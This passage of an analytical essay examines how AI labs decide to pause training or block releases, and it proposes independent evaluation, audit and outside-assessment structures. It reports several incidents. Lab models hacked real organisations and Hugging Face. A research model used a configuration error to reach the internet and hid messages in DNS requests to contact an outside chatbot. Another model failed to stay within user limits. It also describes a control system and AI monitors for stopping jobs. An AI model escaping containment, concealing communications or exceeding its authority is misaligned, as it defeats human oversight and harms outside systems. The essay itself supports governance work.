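Frequent reorganisation makes it hard to say which structure a lab had. OpenAI changed the leadership or position of its safety teams several times in 2026. One of its models could begin training under one structure, go through safety tests under another and cause harm under a third. Comparing the same lab before and after a change would avoid some of the differences between companies, but the lab's models change too, and a year's gain in capability may matter more than a change in leadership.

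Researchers would also need a fair count of incidents. A listed bank has a public share price and must file accounts. AI labs have much more freedom over what they disclose about failed tests, near misses and warnings that managers overruled. A lab with independent, well-funded evaluators might find and publish twenty dangerous behaviours, while a careless lab finds two and publishes neither. Ranking the labs by published incidents would then make the careless one look safer.

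## Who inside a lab can stop a training run or a release?

No study compares the labs' safety records, so the best remaining evidence is each lab's written rules for stopping a model and the few times a lab has stopped one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published such rules. At each lab, safety staff can test a model and advise against releasing it, but senior executives, or a committee they lead, decide whether to release it.

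| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the rules | April 2025, with additions in October 2025 | October 2024 to February 2026 | February and September 2025 |
| Who tests | Safety staff, sometimes with outsiders | Anthropic's evaluators | Teams across Google |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Evaluators, in written reports | The teams that write the safety case |
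| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal council |
| Who can overrule them | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The board | Not disclosed |
| What the lab publishes | Test results and its reasons for launching | Summaries of its reports on capabilities and safeguards | Model cards and risk reports |

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

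OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Before a launch, staff run automated tests on the model, choosing in advance a score on each test that would suggest the model is dangerous. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for slower tests, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.

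If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a report on how well the planned safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can then ask for more evidence or recommend the launch, stronger safeguards, or a more limited release. Its recommendation goes to the chief executive "or a person designated by them", who makes the final decision.

The group cannot block a launch. OpenAI's executives may decide without waiting for its advice, and the framework explicitly rules out a "filibuster". The executives also appoint the group's members and chair to renewable one-year terms. The chair settles any disagreement within the group, so one person chosen by the executives can determine its advice. A member who objects too often could lose the seat within a year by not being reappointed.

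OpenAI did not name the members when it published the framework. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal was the chair and made all the judgements about which protections a model needed. She left the company in July 2026. A former employee told Obsolete that even inside OpenAI they could never tell what the company had promised on safety, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it.

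The July 2026 merger did not formally change this path, because the final decision already belonged to the chief executive, Sam Altman. But the framework does not prevent Altman from designating Mark Chen, the chief research officer, to make that decision. Chen would then be responsible for the people who trained the model, the people who tested it, and the decision to launch it. OpenAI has not said whom, if anyone, Altman has designated.

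Setting the scores in advance leaves less room to argue over what counts as dangerous. But a high score starts a discussion and doesn't stop the launch by itself, because the group also weighs other evidence, including how sound each test was. That is sensible when a test is faulty, but it also gives an executive who is in a hurry to launch room to dispute the result.

A product can also avoid this process if the company decides the framework does not apply to it. The Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Earlier that year, OpenAI had released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing a safety report in which it called the tool a frontier model.

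OpenAI may relax its safety requirements if another company releases a model with similarly dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards. To do so, it must say so publicly, judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. The same executives who want to launch would make that judgement.

OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for going ahead when it launches a major model. Employees can ask for a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, but the public doesn't get one, so outsiders can't tell how often the executives follow the group's advice.

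In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new laws in California and the European Union. It covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the 2025 framework covers those with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For launch decisions, it refers readers to the 2025 framework. California's law requires large developers to follow the framework they publish, so an executive who ignored the process might now expose the company to a fine.

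### What can OpenAI's board do?

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can reverse an executive's decision. Its original members included Altman, other directors and, according to Obsolete, five employees, among them the chief scientist and the head of preparedness. Several members would therefore have reviewed their own work. In September 2024 Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, became its chair. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported that OpenAI was turning the committee into an independent board committee that could delay a release until the model met safety criteria.

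The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI made its business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that its nonprofit parent would keep control of the company. Delaware's attorney general also reviewed the plan. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that had opposed the original plan, lists 20 concessions that the two attorneys general won from OpenAI.

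When OpenAI's directors make decisions about safety and security, they may consider only the company's mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI's nonprofit, acting through the Safety and Security Committee, can also require extra safeguards or halt a release. On paper, this protects the committee from the financial pressure that a head of safety under an ordinary chief executive would still face, because its members have a legal duty to ignore the cost of a delay.

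But the two boards had almost the same members. According to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who was not also a director of the company. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign, argued that this undermined the nonprofit's right to appoint and dismiss the company's directors. To dismiss the company's board, the nonprofit's other directors would have had to dismiss themselves. A director who has just approved a launch schedule on the company's board is also unlikely to halt the launch on the nonprofit's.

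Delaware tried to reduce the overlap by requiring at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). That deadline fell at the end of October 2026. The second director doesn't have to serve on the committee, so Kolter could still be the only committee member without a seat on the company's board.

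The nonprofit also has a financial stake in the company, which CalMatters put at about 26%, then worth $130 billion. CalMatters reported that OpenAI did not answer its questions about how the nonprofit would stay independent. The directors must ignore shareholders' profits when they decide on safety, but a successful launch would also make the nonprofit richer.

Kolter's committee depends on others to tell it about a problem. It can demand reports from OpenAI's executives, but the 2025 framework does not require the Safety Advisory Group to send it warnings that the executives have rejected, or require every high score to go straight to the board. The committee might therefore learn of a dispute only if it asked the right question or an executive volunteered the information.

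Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays until OpenAI had added particular protections. He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. A committee that never uses its power might still have some effect, since executives may hold back a model they expect it to reject, but to outsiders it would look the same as a committee that approves everything.

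### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic gives part of the decision to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2024, it gave this post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. The company's alignment researchers reportedly answered to him as well.

Under version 2 of the policy, evaluators reported on a model's capabilities and, where necessary, its safeguards. Kaplan and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, then decided together whether to proceed. If they chose to, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust first. Employees could report a breach anonymously to the officer, and a report about the officer's own conduct could go to a director instead.

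This is close to a merged structure at the top. Kaplan is a leader of research, although the officer's title suggests an independent check on it. He understands the models and has the rank to hold one back, which NASA's safety staff lacked. But he also has a scientist's interest in seeing the next model work, and as a co-founder he owns part of a company whose value depends on it.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent. Anthropic created it to elect some of the company's directors, eventually a majority, and its trustees own no shares. The trustees cannot halt a model themselves. If they disagreed with a launch, they could question the directors they had chosen and eventually replace them, but replacing them would take far longer than the last ten days before a release. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

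Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to stop training a model if it could not put the required protections in place. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, weakened that commitment. The same month, Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful lab stops alone, less careful labs will build the next generation of models, and the world may be no safer. But leading labs often release comparable models within months of each other, so a lab can nearly always claim that its lead is too small to allow a pause. Amodei and Kaplan can still stop a model, but an evaluator who thinks they should now has a weaker rule to cite.

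### Google DeepMind's councils

Under Google DeepMind's rules, councils make the decision. The lab's Frontier Safety Framework sets early-warning scores, and when a model reaches one, staff must write a plan for dealing with the danger. The February 2025 version named three bodies that might have to approve the plan: the lab's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a Google council for trust and safety compliance. If a model reached a dangerous level, Google could not make it generally available until one of these bodies accepted the safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk was low enough.

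Formally, a council therefore has more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because a launch needs its approval. Its power in practice depends largely on its members. In April 2025 Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the senior director of responsibility, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Neither Ibrahim nor King was in charge of training models, which makes their council more independent of research than OpenAI's chief research officer or Anthropic's chief science officer could be, though both still worked for the company that wanted to launch the model.

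The third version of the framework extended these reviews to cover some large internal uses as well as public releases, so those uses would also need a safety case. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained that a model good enough to speed up AI research could be dangerous when a lab uses it widely internally. Google last updated their announcement on 17 April 2026.

Google has not explained what happens if a council says no and the head of the lab or the chief executive disagrees. It also does not publish the councils' votes or the plans they reject. The planned transfer of about 90 responsibility staff to Google's lobbying division in September 2026 may have changed who prepares the councils' evidence or who sits on them.

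### A week to test GPT-4o

The most detailed account of a launch under pressure is The Washington Post's July 2024 report on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that May. According to the report, OpenAI's preparedness team had about a week to test the model for catastrophic risks. Employees told the newspaper that the company had sent invitations to a launch party before the tests began, and one said that OpenAI had "basically failed at the process". OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

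The team finished its tests, and nobody has shown that GPT-4o caused a catastrophe or that longer testing would have changed the result. But the launch date determined how much the testers could examine. An adviser with the power to delay a launch can insist on another week of testing instead of reporting only what fits into the time available.

This happened two years before the 2026 merger, when preparedness had its own team and leader. In July 2024, OpenAI reassigned that leader, Aleksander Mądry, to research on reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power. If that is right, having a named team was not enough to protect the team's timetable, and its power depended heavily on Mądry.

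The pressure seems to have continued. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI told Obsolete that the description was not very fair and that its practices were still rigorous. OpenAI's new framework relied more on automated tests, which the company said suited a faster schedule. Automated tests can make a short testing period thorough, but only for dangers that someone already knows how to measure.

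### The pause on Astra in August 2026

OpenAI acted much faster on Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reported that tests over the previous few days had shown a large advance in hacking skills. The night before, the company had concluded that it could not rule out a critical level. At that level, a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

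OpenAI went from a worrying test to a public announcement within days, which is what supporters of integration would hope for. But it paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted internet access.

The 2025 framework seems to require more. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a critical standard. The framework described security practices only for the lower level, called high. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet found Astra to be critical, only failed to rule it out, and that its new requirements supplied the missing standard. But in its May 2026 document, OpenAI reported that it had treated earlier models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they did. If it had applied the same caution to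 Astra, the promise to halt would have applied to all development of the model until the new standard was ready.

OpenAI went further on 18 August, announcing that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while staff ran smaller experiments to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* adds that the paused work on Astra would not resume until staff had moved it to the more secure systems. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement.

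The person who decided on the pause is unnamed, but under the framework it should have been Altman or his delegate. Mia Glaese, who had run both alignment research and the safety teams since July, explained the policy to the press. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, she said people could not proceed with their work until the training runs met the requirements, however long that took.

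Her statement is the best evidence that the merged organisation could delay research. An executive in the research division was telling researchers to wait, and they apparently did. But OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face less than a month earlier, and the company gave that incident as one reason for the changes. At the same briefing, the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance the field. The pause shows that OpenAI's leaders will accept a delay of a few weeks after a public failure, but it is little evidence of what they would do if safety staff asked for the same delay when nothing had recently gone wrong.

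### Anthropic's halted tests

Anthropic stopped some of its own work that summer, also after an incident. At the end of July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that staff had set up incorrectly. On 31 August it announced that it had halted cyber evaluations involving outside partners and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a simulated task, such as repairing a program or searching a network, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

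The announcement did not credit the decision to Kaplan, Amodei or anyone else. In February, Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause, so that promise did not require the company to stop. Its leaders evidently stopped the work because they judged it too dangerous. A sceptic of written commitments could cite this as proof that good judgement matters more than rules.

Anthropic gave up fairly little, though, because it paused particular tests and training tasks rather than cancelling a model that customers were waiting for. Halting evaluations also has a downside for safety, because a lab that stops testing for hacking skills learns less about them. Since Anthropic's alignment researchers seem to report through research, the case suggests that an integrated lab can stop dangerous work once it knows about it. But the tests dated back to April, so Anthropic took months to find out.

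### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the model contacted an outside chatbot by hiding messages in DNS requests, which computers normally use to look up internet addresses. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models for the second time in three months. Training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet.

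At the end of September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits its users set. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, presents the decision as an example of its safety process at work.

This case is better evidence for the merged structure than the August pause is. OpenAI cancelled a planned launch because of its own test results, before the model had harmed any customer. The teams that reported to the head of research had presumably produced those results. The company cancelled the launch while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety staff inside research can never stop a release.

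But in the same fortnight there had been a containment failure, a training pause and reports that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Launching a model known to exceed its authority would have been reckless commercially as well as technically. Public accounts attribute the decision to OpenAI as a company, so it is unclear whether safety staff had to persuade the executives. Only a disagreement would show who has the authority to stop a run or release, and none became public in this case or during that summer's pauses.

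In August TNW had proposed judging the new organisation by whether OpenAI announced its next pause or somebody else discovered it. By that test the results were mixed, because OpenAI disclosed the training pause itself but The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the shelved release.

The pauses also have to be compared with the number of times a pause might have been justified. CBS News reported that when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". No court has examined that figure, and many of the incidents may have been trivial. If even a few were serious, somebody at OpenAI decided that work could continue after them, and outsiders cannot see those decisions.

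### Stopping a training job within 35 seconds

The labs wrote their safety frameworks mainly for releases, which left a gap at OpenAI in July. The models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, and one of them had not been released to the public. A committee that reviews a model before launch can do little about harm the model causes while researchers are still working on it.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs, called Control Room. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every research job gets an identification number. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If someone has stopped the job, Control Room blocks the request. The longest delay between an order to stop and the last output is 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, no job can get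 any output.

Another AI model monitors each frontier model during training and can itself order Control Room to end the job. The Insider reports that such a monitor caught the September incident. Using a monitor removes one weakness of relying on people, who may hesitate to stop a job because of their annual reviews or because they are looking forward to a launch. People still choose what the monitor looks for, how sensitive it is, and whether to restart a job it has stopped.

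Researchers need an approved safety case before any job in which a model acts on its own. That moves part of the decision to the start of the work, when a refusal wastes little effort. Raj does not say who approves these cases. OpenAI's November document requires a safety review at each stage from research to release, but makes the Safety Advisory Group's involvement in those decisions optional. If the approver is a research manager with an experiment to finish, Control Room can be relied on to stop only the jobs that manager wants stopped.

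## How can a lab combine closeness with independence?

A lab can place some of its safety staff within core research and keep others separate. Alignment researchers need access to the training run, while whoever approves a risky experiment or a release needs some independence from the people seeking approval. Banks, chemical plants and aircraft makers have long separated such jobs, and a lab could copy some of their practices.

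### Who does what in the three lines

Many large companies divide responsibility for risk into three lines of defence. The first line runs the business and manages the risks that come with it. The second provides expert help to the first, but also monitors and challenges it. The third, internal audit, checks the other two and reports to the board. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett describes how an AI company could fill each line.

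In a lab, the first line would be the leaders of individual research projects and, above them, the executive in charge of research. They would have to find, estimate and reduce risks, for instance by training a model differently or limiting who can use it. Schuett generally advises against splitting the final responsibility between several executives, because that dilutes it. On this view, it is normal for Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, to be responsible for safety as well as research. But he also seems to oversee the people who should be challenging him.

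The second line would be mainly risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff, with a chief risk officer in charge of risk management. They would write policies, train researchers and check whether the precautions work. Schuett thinks labs should probably not give these duties to their technical safety or ethics teams, which rarely see managing risk as their job. Alignment researchers would then stay in the first line, where they can change how a model learns. Evaluators fit the second line better than he suggests, because much of their work is testing the first line's claims.

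Internal auditors would look for ways around the lab's policies, hire outsiders to attack a model, and assess whether the three lines work. Directors are usually part-time and depend on what executives tell them, so Schuett argues they need an ally inside the company who doesn't answer to those executives.

### Blurred duties, false comfort and cost

Critics say the three lines blur responsibility, so people leave problems to each other. Schuett quotes the complaint that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The second line may also lack the skill to challenge researchers, or may not realise that it sees only what they choose to show it. The extra layers also cost money and slow decisions.

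Schuett accepts these weaknesses but thinks a company can reduce them by setting up the lines well. He thinks rival schemes with four or five lines would add complexity without necessarily solving anything. On cost, he argues that when a risk is catastrophic, it is better for two teams to do the same check than for neither to do it. Some object that good people matter more than organizational structure. He replies that a lab needs both, because capable staff can still each assume that someone else is responsible for a risk.

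His first reply makes the scheme hard to test, because its supporters can blame any failure on poor implementation. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the scheme said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better. A survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany suggested that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. But passing an audit might make a manager feel safer even if the risk hasn't fallen.

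### Jonas Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that labs need the third line, internal audit, in particular. An auditor could examine why a lab ran one test and not another, and whether the results predict how a model behaves in real use. A pause is so expensive that everyone involved has a reason to decide that the safeguards are adequate, and staff may follow a safety framework only on paper. An auditor who interviews staff and attends their meetings, including those about awkward scores, might notice this even when the documents look perfect.

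The board would then hear from the chief risk officer about how large a risk is and from the head of audit about how much to trust that estimate. Auditors could also receive warnings from staff. In Schuett's example, an engineer believes a model shows signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the auditors, who would take the case to the board while keeping sensitive details inside the company.

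Audits can delay a release, though. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in the methods, which could have added weeks or months. He thinks such a delay could also benefit the company, because a rushed product can be costly. Alphabet, for example, lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

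The other two limits he names are harder to fix. Senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors, and few people understand both auditing and AI. Schuett suggests hiring auditors and teaching them about AI, and training AI governance experts as auditors. When he wrote, none of the leading developers seemed to have an internal audit function that assessed how well they managed AI risk. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) addresses practical questions he left open, such as how much technical access auditors need, whether to employ them or hire them from outside, and how often they should audit.

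### Independence by degrees

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as the automatic shutdown of a chemical plant, requires assessors to be more independent as the stakes rise. Its four levels set how reliably a safety function must work. According to Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, an independent person may assess a system at level 1 or 2, though an independent department is preferable at level 2. At level 3, the assessor must be at least an independent department and preferably an independent organisation. Level 4 requires an independent organisation.

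Sammarco and Fries (2003), in *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, adapted these rules for American mines. If a failure could kill someone, they strongly recommend a third party and advise against relying on one independent person. They also list reasons to choose more independence, including complexity, new technology, a lack of experience with similar designs and no service record. Nearly all of these reasons apply to a new frontier model.

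Under this definition, a third party can be a division of the same company if it has separate management and resources. An evaluation team under a head of research might therefore count as an independent department but not as a third party, because the same executive controls the managers and money of both the evaluation and research teams. A lab could reach the highest grade without hiring outsiders, but only if it gave its evaluators their own budget and reporting line.

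An independent review can start early, too. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* describes five points at which assessors can review a plant's safety system. The review just before start-up is mandatory. The two before installation are optional, but engineers often recommend them because design errors are expensive to fix later. One or two assessors typically prepare for a few days, then spend a day or two on interviews and spot checks. An AI lab could likewise have people outside the project review its test plan before training begins, so evaluators could be involved early without joining the research team.

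The number of independent checks that aircraft software needs also depends on how bad a failure would be. DO-178C, the standard for software in airliners, sets objectives according to that severity. Some must be met "with independence", which means that someone other than the developer verifies the software. The table gives the number of these objectives, as listed in Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*.

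| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Even at level A, more than half of the objectives don't require independence, so developers can do much of the safety work themselves. An AI lab could similarly reserve its independent staff for the checks where a biased answer would do the most harm.

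However, somebody has to choose the grade. The grades that Boeing chose for MCAS and OpenAI chose for GPT-4.1 both meant less scrutiny. If the head of research chooses the grade, a lab can have strict rules for dangerous models and seldom apply them.

### What the EU and California ask for

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains something close to the three lines. It sets out four duties for large-scale risks: overseeing how the developer manages them, taking responsibility for managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate.

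A company can presume that it has allocated these duties properly if a board committee or another independent body oversees the work, executives in charge of activities such as research and product development own the risks, at least one other executive supports and monitors those executives, and someone such as a head of internal audit provides the assurance. The executive in the supporting and monitoring role must not also be responsible for research or product development.

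OpenAI signed the code in 2025. Under this pattern, Chen could be responsible for the risks, but he could not also be the executive who monitors how the company manages them. OpenAI could assign the monitoring to someone else, or argue that it meets the code's aims in another way.

The code also asks companies to give the responsible people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Staff who assess risks should have enough independence to do so without bias, and companies should not retaliate against workers who report well-founded concerns about these risks to the authorities. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to comply with binding rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026, including by requesting information and recalling models.

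California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets labs choose their own structure. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must cover, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows it and how the company manages catastrophic risks from its own use of its models. A fully merged lab can comply if it describes how it does these things and then does them.

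The California Legislature's *SB 53* protects employees responsible for assessing or managing AI risks if they report dangers internally or to regulators, as Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share such reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter, except with any officer or director the report accuses.

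These protections depend partly on job descriptions. An evaluator is clearly covered, but an engineer who trains models and is not formally responsible for risk may not be, even if she reports the same danger. A lab that merges its teams should therefore write that responsibility into the contracts of everyone who has it. The law also does not list journalists or outside researchers among the people an employee may tell, so it might not have settled OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it fired.

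### A design for 1,000 technical staff

The following design is for an imagined lab with 1,000 technical staff. The headcounts are invented because no study has established how many evaluators or auditors a lab needs.

| Group | Headcount | Budget and reporting line | Right to information | Appraiser | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and safeguards staff | 140 | Research budget; head of research | Training data, logs and checkpoints, as members of research teams | Research managers, with a written comment from the head of evaluation | Release officer |
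| Capability evaluators | 40 | Own budget, with 3% of the lab's computing power; head of evaluation, who reports to the chief executive | The same records, without having to ask | Head of evaluation, whose own appraisal needs the board safety committee's consent | Release officer, then safety committee |
| Release officer and staff | 6 | Budget set by the board; safety committee | Raw results from both sides and interviews with any employee | Safety committee | Full board |
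| Internal auditors | 8 | Budget set by the board; audit committee | All records and meetings that concern safety decisions | Audit committee | Full board |

The head of evaluation comments on the appraisals of alignment and safeguards staff to discourage them from drifting into product work. Five of the 40 evaluators sit with training teams for a year at a time to pick up knowledge that nobody writes down. Rotating them loses some of this knowledge but makes them less likely to become too attached to a model. Evaluators receive cash instead of company shares, though this would probably make evaluators harder to recruit.

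The release officer doesn't manage the evaluators. The head of research argues for a launch, the head of evaluation presents the evidence against it, and she decides. She also sets the thresholds before testing begins, and only she can grant exceptions, like the technical authority proposed for NASA. She can stop a training run, an internal use or a release. The chief executive can't overrule her but can appeal to the safety committee, which must answer in writing within three days. When the committee reviews her performance, it counts needless stops as well as missed dangers.

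The three independent groups have 54 people, or about 5% of the technical staff. The lab also sets aside 3% of its computing power, which researchers may not borrow before a launch. The board is the weakest part of the design, because a committee of directors who want the launch as much as the chief executive does could overturn every decision to stop it.

### A disputed result

Suppose this lab tests the model from the earlier example ten days before launch, and the model takes over a simulated company network in nine of twenty runs. That is above the 30% threshold the release officer set months ago. The evaluator posts the result in the training team's channel, and the release officer automatically receives a copy. By evening, a colleague who sits with the training team has told the evaluator about the late round of training on coding tasks.

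Two of the nine successes exploited a flaw in the test. That leaves seven, or 35%, and the head of research says this could be luck. It's a fair objection. If the runs are independent and the model's true success rate is $p$, the chance of at least $k$ successes in $n$ runs is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

With 20 runs, the threshold is six successes. A model with a true rate of 25% would reach it 38% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 40% would fall short 13% of the time. With 100 runs, those error rates fall to about 15% and less than 2%. The evaluators have their own chips, so they repair the test and run it 100 times. Six days before launch, they have 41 successes, which luck is unlikely to explain.

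The head of research now asks for an exception, because the simulated network had no security staff who might have noticed the attack. The head of evaluation replies that nobody has measured how much such staff would help. Safeguards staff offer to deliver a filter within a week, while alignment researchers would rather repeat the coding round, which would take three weeks. Five days before launch, the release officer refuses the exception but allows a release with the filter to 50 customers whose use the lab can monitor.

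The chief executive appeals, and the safety committee upholds the decision two days before the launch date. If the committee had overturned it, the model would have shipped on time, but the directors' written reasons would have been on file. After three weeks of retraining, the model succeeds in 12 runs out of 100 on the old test and 14 out of 100 on a version its developers have never seen. The release officer approves it for general release. Months later, the auditors find that one research team took two days to give the evaluators access to its logs, and they report this to the board.

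The outcome depended on the evaluators choosing a rigorous enough test. If they had chosen a network that was easier to defend and given the model weaker tools, they might have recorded three successes in twenty, and the release officer would have had nothing to decide. The auditors may therefore be most useful when they examine the choice of tests.

### Signs of failure

A lab could adopt this design and then let it weaken. Directors, auditors and staff can watch for the following signs, though each may have a harmless explanation.

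| Sign | What to count | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Test time shrinks | Days between the final version of a model and its launch | Automated tests have become faster |
| Overruled advice leaves no record | Written objections, compared with those that staff describe in confidential interviews | Executives accepted the advice after a conversation |
| Posts stay vacant | Months without a permanent head of evaluation, release officer or head of audit | Few people can do the job |
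| Researchers borrow the evaluators' chips | Reserved computing time that evaluators did not receive | The evaluators didn't need it that week |
| Exceptions accumulate | Exceptions that nobody has reviewed for a year | The original threshold was too crude |
| Thresholds move after a bad result | Dates of changes, compared with dates of tests | The test had a real fault |
| More products escape review | Launches that managers classed as outside the safety framework | The products were minor updates |
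| Evaluators' careers stall | Promotions and departures, compared with those of researchers | The group is too small for a fair comparison |

If a release officer has never stopped anything, her record is as hard to interpret as that of OpenAI's board committee. The auditors could look at the cases closest to the threshold and check whether she asked for more evidence or just accepted the research division's account. Several warning signs together should worry a board more than any one alone, especially if testing time shrinks while a senior post is vacant.

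Outsiders can see launch dates and sometimes vacancies. To count borrowed chips or unrecorded objections, they need access to the lab's internal records and staff who feel free to talk.

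## Can outside assessors make up for weak internal independence?

A lab could keep its safety staff inside research and still get an independent check from another organisation. Its evaluators would stay close to the model, and the head of research might continue to set their pay. But an outsider whose pay she doesn't set would look at the same evidence and report publicly on whether the lab's account was true. A manager tempted to move a bad result to an appendix would know that the outsider might find it there.

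Outside assessors used to test models mostly through an external interface, shortly before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's claims about capabilities and safeguards, or to add evidence for them. An assessor working that way could hardly have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI's own tests. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) argues that the risks depend on how a lab uses and governs its models internally. It recommends that embedded assessors examine at least how a lab monitors its own AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and how well its models are aligned.

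### What does an outside check need?

Assessors need to see roughly what the lab's own staff see. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until 2024, now heads AVERI, an organisation that develops ways to audit AI labs. AVERI argued in its founding framework that credible audits depend on deep access, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). In October 2026 METR proposed a practical standard of code and infrastructure access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Under that standard, a lab can't easily call a log irrelevant if its own researchers would open it to answer the same question.

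Records leave things out, so assessors also have to talk to staff, and it matters a great deal who picks the staff. Suppose five of a lab's 100 safety employees know that a manager played down a test result, and the lab gives the assessor ten names. Even if the lab drew those names at random, the chance that the list included at least one of the five would be only

$$1 - \frac{\binom{95}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 42\%$$

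A lab with something to hide wouldn't pick employees at random. But if every employee may contact the assessor privately, any one of the five can reach the assessor by sending a message.

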